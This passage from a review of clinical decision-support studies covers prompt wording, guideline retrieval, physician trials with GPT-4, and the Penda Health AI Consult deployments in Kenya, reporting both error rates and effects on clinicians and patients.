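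The best wording for GPT-4 was not the best for other models. Four of the five GPT-3.5 set-ups did best with the plain request, and Bard did best with the instruction to work step by step. The three-expert wording scored only 35.3% in one of the set-ups that used GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface. A hospital therefore can't assume that a prompt that succeeded in a paper will work on its own system.

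Repeating a question often changed the rating. For GPT-4 on the website, agreement across the five answers was between 0.33 and 0.53 (kappa). With the temperature set to zero and the plain request, two versions of GPT-3.5 were almost perfectly repeatable (0.98), but the more accurate one was right only 55.3% of the time.

That version had also been trained further on the guideline's recommendations and the reasons behind them. Together with the hepatitis C results, this suggests that giving a model the guideline with the question works better than training it on the guideline, although GPT-3.5 was already a weak model.

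### Telling a model to act as a dentist

People often recommend giving the model a professional role. In a 2026 dental study, Güngör Us and colleagues began half of their prompts with "You are an experienced endodontist" (a specialist in treating the inside of the tooth). More than 90% of each of the four models' answers were already correct, so there was little room for improvement.

The role affected the models' errors differently. With the role, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "no" to 10.2% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes", up from 3.7%. DeepSeek-V3's rate of wrong "yes" answers fell from 10.3% to 6.3% with the role, and it never wrongly answered "no". GPT-5's rate of wrong "yes" answers hardly changed, at 15.1% and 15.9%.

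None of these changes was statistically significant, and they may depend on very few questions. Gemini's percentages correspond to 4 and 11 wrong answers out of 108. Each question contributed nine answers, so a single question that Gemini answered differently could account for the whole increase. The study gives no reason to expect that assigning a role helps, but it doesn't prove that doing so causes harm.

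Assigning GPT-4 a role in the prompt adds no medical information, which may be why it has so little effect. The follow-up questions that raised GPT-4's agreement with tumour boards worked better, partly because they contained hints about what was missing.

### Errors that remain when the model has the guideline

Giving GPT-4 the guideline text mainly corrects recall errors, such as an outdated treatment threshold or an invented recommendation. It can't supply patient details missing from the prompt, and it only partly helps the model select the recommendation that applies.

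*Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 31 studies, shows how easily missing guideline text can be confused with missing facts about the patient. Its abstract credits retrieval with raising specificity from 35% to 75%, but that gain came from giving the model the complete patient chart in a study on detecting bloodstream infections caused by catheters. Without the full chart, the model had raised false alarms. In one of the reviewed studies, tools with retrieval scored 94.4% on questions about guidelines and general models scored 92.9%, so retrieval may add little when a model already knows the material.

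Structured patient notes also matter for liver cancer. *PHENO-RAG* tested models on 489 real clinical notes. The best model's advice exactly matched the specialist team's recommendation in 18.2% of cases when it had only the original notes, and in 66.9% when it had structured notes, worked examples and guideline retrieval. On NOHARM, the clinical tools with retrieval had the lowest rates of severe error, but they still made some severe errors.

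### How guidelines would have to be published

Most guidelines are laid out for people to read. For retrieval to work well, expert bodies would have to publish each recommendation as a self-contained passage that states which patients it covers, its exceptions, its strength, and its country and date. Splitting the document into passages could then no longer separate a drug from its contraindications. The expert bodies would also have to write text versions of tables and flowcharts, so that each hospital doesn't have to make its own. The German breast cancer chatbot already uses a machine-readable guideline.

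Hospitals also need permission to use guideline text. Copyright restricted Ong and colleagues to local drug references and protocols, so a system may have to leave out the most relevant guideline.

Updating is harder, because retrieval can't make up for a guideline that is out of date. The German-language guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer, dated from 2021, and its replacement appeared in October 2025, about 20 months after work on it began. May (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, tested whether models could speed up the process. Two months before the new guideline was published, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high searched the web and proposed their own updates. Their proposals matched 37% and 40% of the 30 substantive changes, respectively, counting partial matches as half. Both models also overstated new evidence and presented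 drugs approved only in the United States or Japan as standard care, and o4-mini-high cited 12 studies that don't exist.

The models were more useful for checking guidelines that experts had already written. In 28 recently updated guidelines, they found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document, such as typos and inconsistencies. They also found several errors that could affect patients, including invalid scoring formulas and incorrect definitions of cancer stages. A retrieval system would pass these errors on to the doctor with an accurate citation, so guideline panels should run this check before publication. They could also release test questions with each new edition so that hospitals could confirm their systems no longer give the old advice.

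## What happens when clinicians receive the advice

A model's error rate is the share of its advice that is wrong, but the clinician makes the final decision about the patient's care. Clinicians may follow or reject bad advice, and they may ignore good advice. The risk to the patient therefore depends on how often the clinician would have been wrong without the advice, how many of those errors the advice prevents, and how many right decisions it changes to wrong ones.

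In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an answer from a retrieval system built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, along with its sources, and could change their own.

| Physician's first answer | Right after seeing the advice | Wrong after seeing the advice |
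|---|---|---|
| Right (521) | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong (215) | 110 | 105 |

The advice reduced the share of wrong answers from 29% to 17%, but 23 answers that had been right became wrong.

The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the system's answer. When the system was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they didn't. When the system was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the system's answer and in 23 of 25 if they didn't. Showing sources may therefore make a wrong answer more convincing, although it is meant as a safeguard. The evidence is only suggestive, because physicians who were already inclined to accept an answer may have been more willing to see support for it in the source.

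### Physicians using GPT-4 on written cases

The main trial of GPT-4 as an aid to treatment decisions, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), ran from November 2023 to April 2024. It randomised 92 physicians in general medical specialties to use either GPT-4 plus their ordinary references or the references alone. The physicians had an hour for up to five cases based on real patients. They received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers.

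The cases had no single right answer. For example, a doctor who finds a 2 cm lump in a patient's lung by chance might order a biopsy at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, but order only repeat scans if the patient has a short time to live. According to a preprint of the trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), a panel of five experts drew up a scoring list for each case, with points for every answer they considered reasonable. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. A score of 40% isn't a failing mark, since few physicians would think of everything on the list.

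| | Physicians with GPT-4 | Physicians without GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 43.0% | 35.7% | 43.7% |
| Average time per case | 13.4 minutes | 11.5 minutes | not reported |
| Answers with potential for severe harm | 7.7% | 7.5% | not reported |

Physicians who had GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2), after adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, and took about two minutes longer per case. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, but that comparison is imprecise because it uses only 25 answers from GPT-4, five per case.

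Some of the gain came from physicians writing longer answers. Graders gave points for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones, so a longer answer had more chances to score. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points, still statistically significant. The harm ratings partly make up for the lack of penalties, and they show no sign that GPT-4 made the physicians' answers more dangerous or safer.

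The same group's earlier trial, on diagnosis, found no clear benefit. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, suggests that the two trials may have had different results because of the tasks, the scoring or the way physicians used GPT-4. The scoring seems a likely reason, since a scoring list that gives points for every reasonable idea favors a model that produces many.

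Physicians in the diagnosis trial scored 76%, while the model they could consult scored 92% alone, so they had access to better answers than they gave. Changing how a tool presents its advice may narrow that gap. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and a customised GPT model diagnosed each case separately, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The model alone scored 90%.

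### What the meta-analyses add

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians working with and without a model, but could pool only two or three for any one outcome. For diagnostic accuracy, the 95% interval ran from a twelfth of the unassisted rate to 33 times that rate, too wide to show whether using a model helped. They found no overall difference in time. In studies of medical notes, the model improved the quality of the writing, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%.

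The only significant result was a gain of 4.9 points (95% interval 0.65 to 9.12) on combined scores for diagnosis and management, pooled from two studies. Those two are evidently the GPT-4 trials described above, because combining their results by a standard method gives exactly the same average and interval. The meta-analysis therefore adds no new evidence on this point. Its prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. It is this wide mostly because it is based on only two studies.

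A larger meta-analysis, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025), covers only diagnosis. It pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that LLM assistance improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.12 to 0.29). That gain would move an average physician to about the 58th percentile of unassisted physicians. It is small but fairly well established, at least for the kinds of cases these studies used.

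### GPT-4o in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its clinicians a tool called AI Consult in February 2024. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after shorter training than physicians. In the first version, the clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, and GPT-4o read the notes and suggested diagnoses, tests and treatment.

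*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the use of a GPT-4o-based system at 16 clinics from July to September 2024. Clinicians used the system in 47% of consultations. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of those consultations, comparing the clinician's first notes, GPT-4o's advice and the final record.

| Finding | Encounters (of 1,469) |
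|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 (37%) |
| Advice fully or mostly in line with local guidelines | 1,455 (99%) |
| Advice contained a harmful recommendation | 115 (7.8%) |
| Harmful recommendation fully or partly in the final record | 67 (4.6%) |
| Advice led the clinician to remove a risk fully | 67 (4.6%) |
| Advice led the clinician to reduce a risk | 51 (3.5%) |
| Advice led to no change in the record | 917 (62%) |

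The advice fully removed a risk in 67 encounters, and a harmful recommendation reached the record in the same number. Including partial reductions, the advice reduced a risk in 118 encounters (8.0%), nearly twice as often as it added one. The paper's abstract reports that clinicians "fully mitigated" the risk in all 118, but that figure includes partial mitigation.

Penda's quality team checked what happened to the patients who received potentially harmful advice and found no resulting injuries. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, the reviewers rated 37 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor ones. These ratings are partly subjective because most records had a single reviewer, and one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37. Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 cases from the first version and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, they would almost certainly have found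 some, so the two groups probably defined harm differently.

### How advice can follow a guideline and still be harmful

Only 14 of the 1,469 answers failed the guideline check, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful answers passed it. This could happen because reviewers passed an answer if its management advice as a whole "mostly" aligned with guidelines, but a single bad element was enough to make it harmful. An answer might recommend the right fluids, tests and follow-up for a child with diarrhoea but add an unnecessary antibiotic. Inappropriate drugs were the most common problem, in 54 answers.

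Advice can also follow the guideline for the wrong disease. In 37 answers, GPT-4o failed to mention an important alternative diagnosis, and in 17 it gave an incorrect one. The paper describes a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen, for whom GPT-4o didn't suggest a pregnancy test. Advice on appendicitis or a urinary infection could be faultless and still miss a pregnancy outside the womb, which can be fatal.

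Other errors came from misreading the notes. GPT-4o expanded "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", a mistake a clinician would easily spot. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A clinician might act on that error. Reviewers found fabricated or inaccurate content of this kind in 3.4% of answers.

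Clinicians caught some of the harmful advice. In one published case, the clinician overrode an unsafe recommendation, made the right diagnosis and referred the patient. In another, the clinician followed the advice and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic.

### Why clinicians ignored good advice

Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful guidance. The two figures aren't comparable. When the team later audited the cases it had classed as major concerns, it found that most were omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who never read such an answer would leave the treatment in place and appear to have followed the harmful advice, whereas following good advice usually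 required the clinician to change something.

The evidence that clinicians neglect good advice is clearer. In 362 encounters, about a quarter of the total, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan even though GPT-4o had given helpful guidance. Physicians in the NOHARM study also often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, so the problem isn't limited to Kenya or to clinicians with less training.

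Some of the reasons were practical. Clinicians told researchers they lost confidence in the tool when it recommended tests or drugs their clinic didn't have. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that, during development of the second version, when advice arrived as the patient left for the pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

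Penda redesigned the tool so that it ran in the background whenever a clinician finished a section of the record. It showed a green tick if GPT-4o found no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and, for serious ones, a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge. The new instructions also summarised the relevant guidelines. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. In the first month, those who could see the red warnings left only slightly fewer problems uncorrected than those who couldn't. Penda then added coaching and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues, and the difference grew.

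The study covered about 39,600 visits (the abstract gives 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579). Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's other figures imply that treatment errors occurred in roughly 48% of visits with the tool and 55% without it. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis, which is a reason for another team to confirm the results.

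### Effects on patients

Few researchers have tested whether fewer errors in the record lead to healthier patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real patient data. Among patients in Korom and colleagues' study who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than four in ten patients answered.

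*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in the same network, designed to measure patient outcomes. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version of AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

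The tool showed no clear effect on treatment failure, before or after adjustment for clinic and clinician. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other, while a second had 90 and 585.

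The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, which is a large effect to expect when 98% of patients recover without a treatment failure. Its estimate is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. This trial had 33 such events, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool.

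The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasises a more favourable result. Experts who reviewed 2,000 records were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool (odds about 1.7 times as high for each). However, the tool led clinicians to write fuller notes, and an expert who has only the notes may mistake better writing for better care. Measures that depend less on writing, such as whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure, showed no improvement, although some covered few patients.

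Clinicians still ignored much of the advice. The experts examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716. A newer model would probably give better advice than GPT-4o, but most of these serious warnings were already sound, so it might change little unless clinicians also acted on more of them.

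An effect on patients may be easier to detect in hospital, where serious complications are much more common. The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* is a planned randomised trial with 1,000 intensive care patients. Its main outcome is medical errors, so even this trial may provide more evidence about clinicians' decisions than about whether patients survive.
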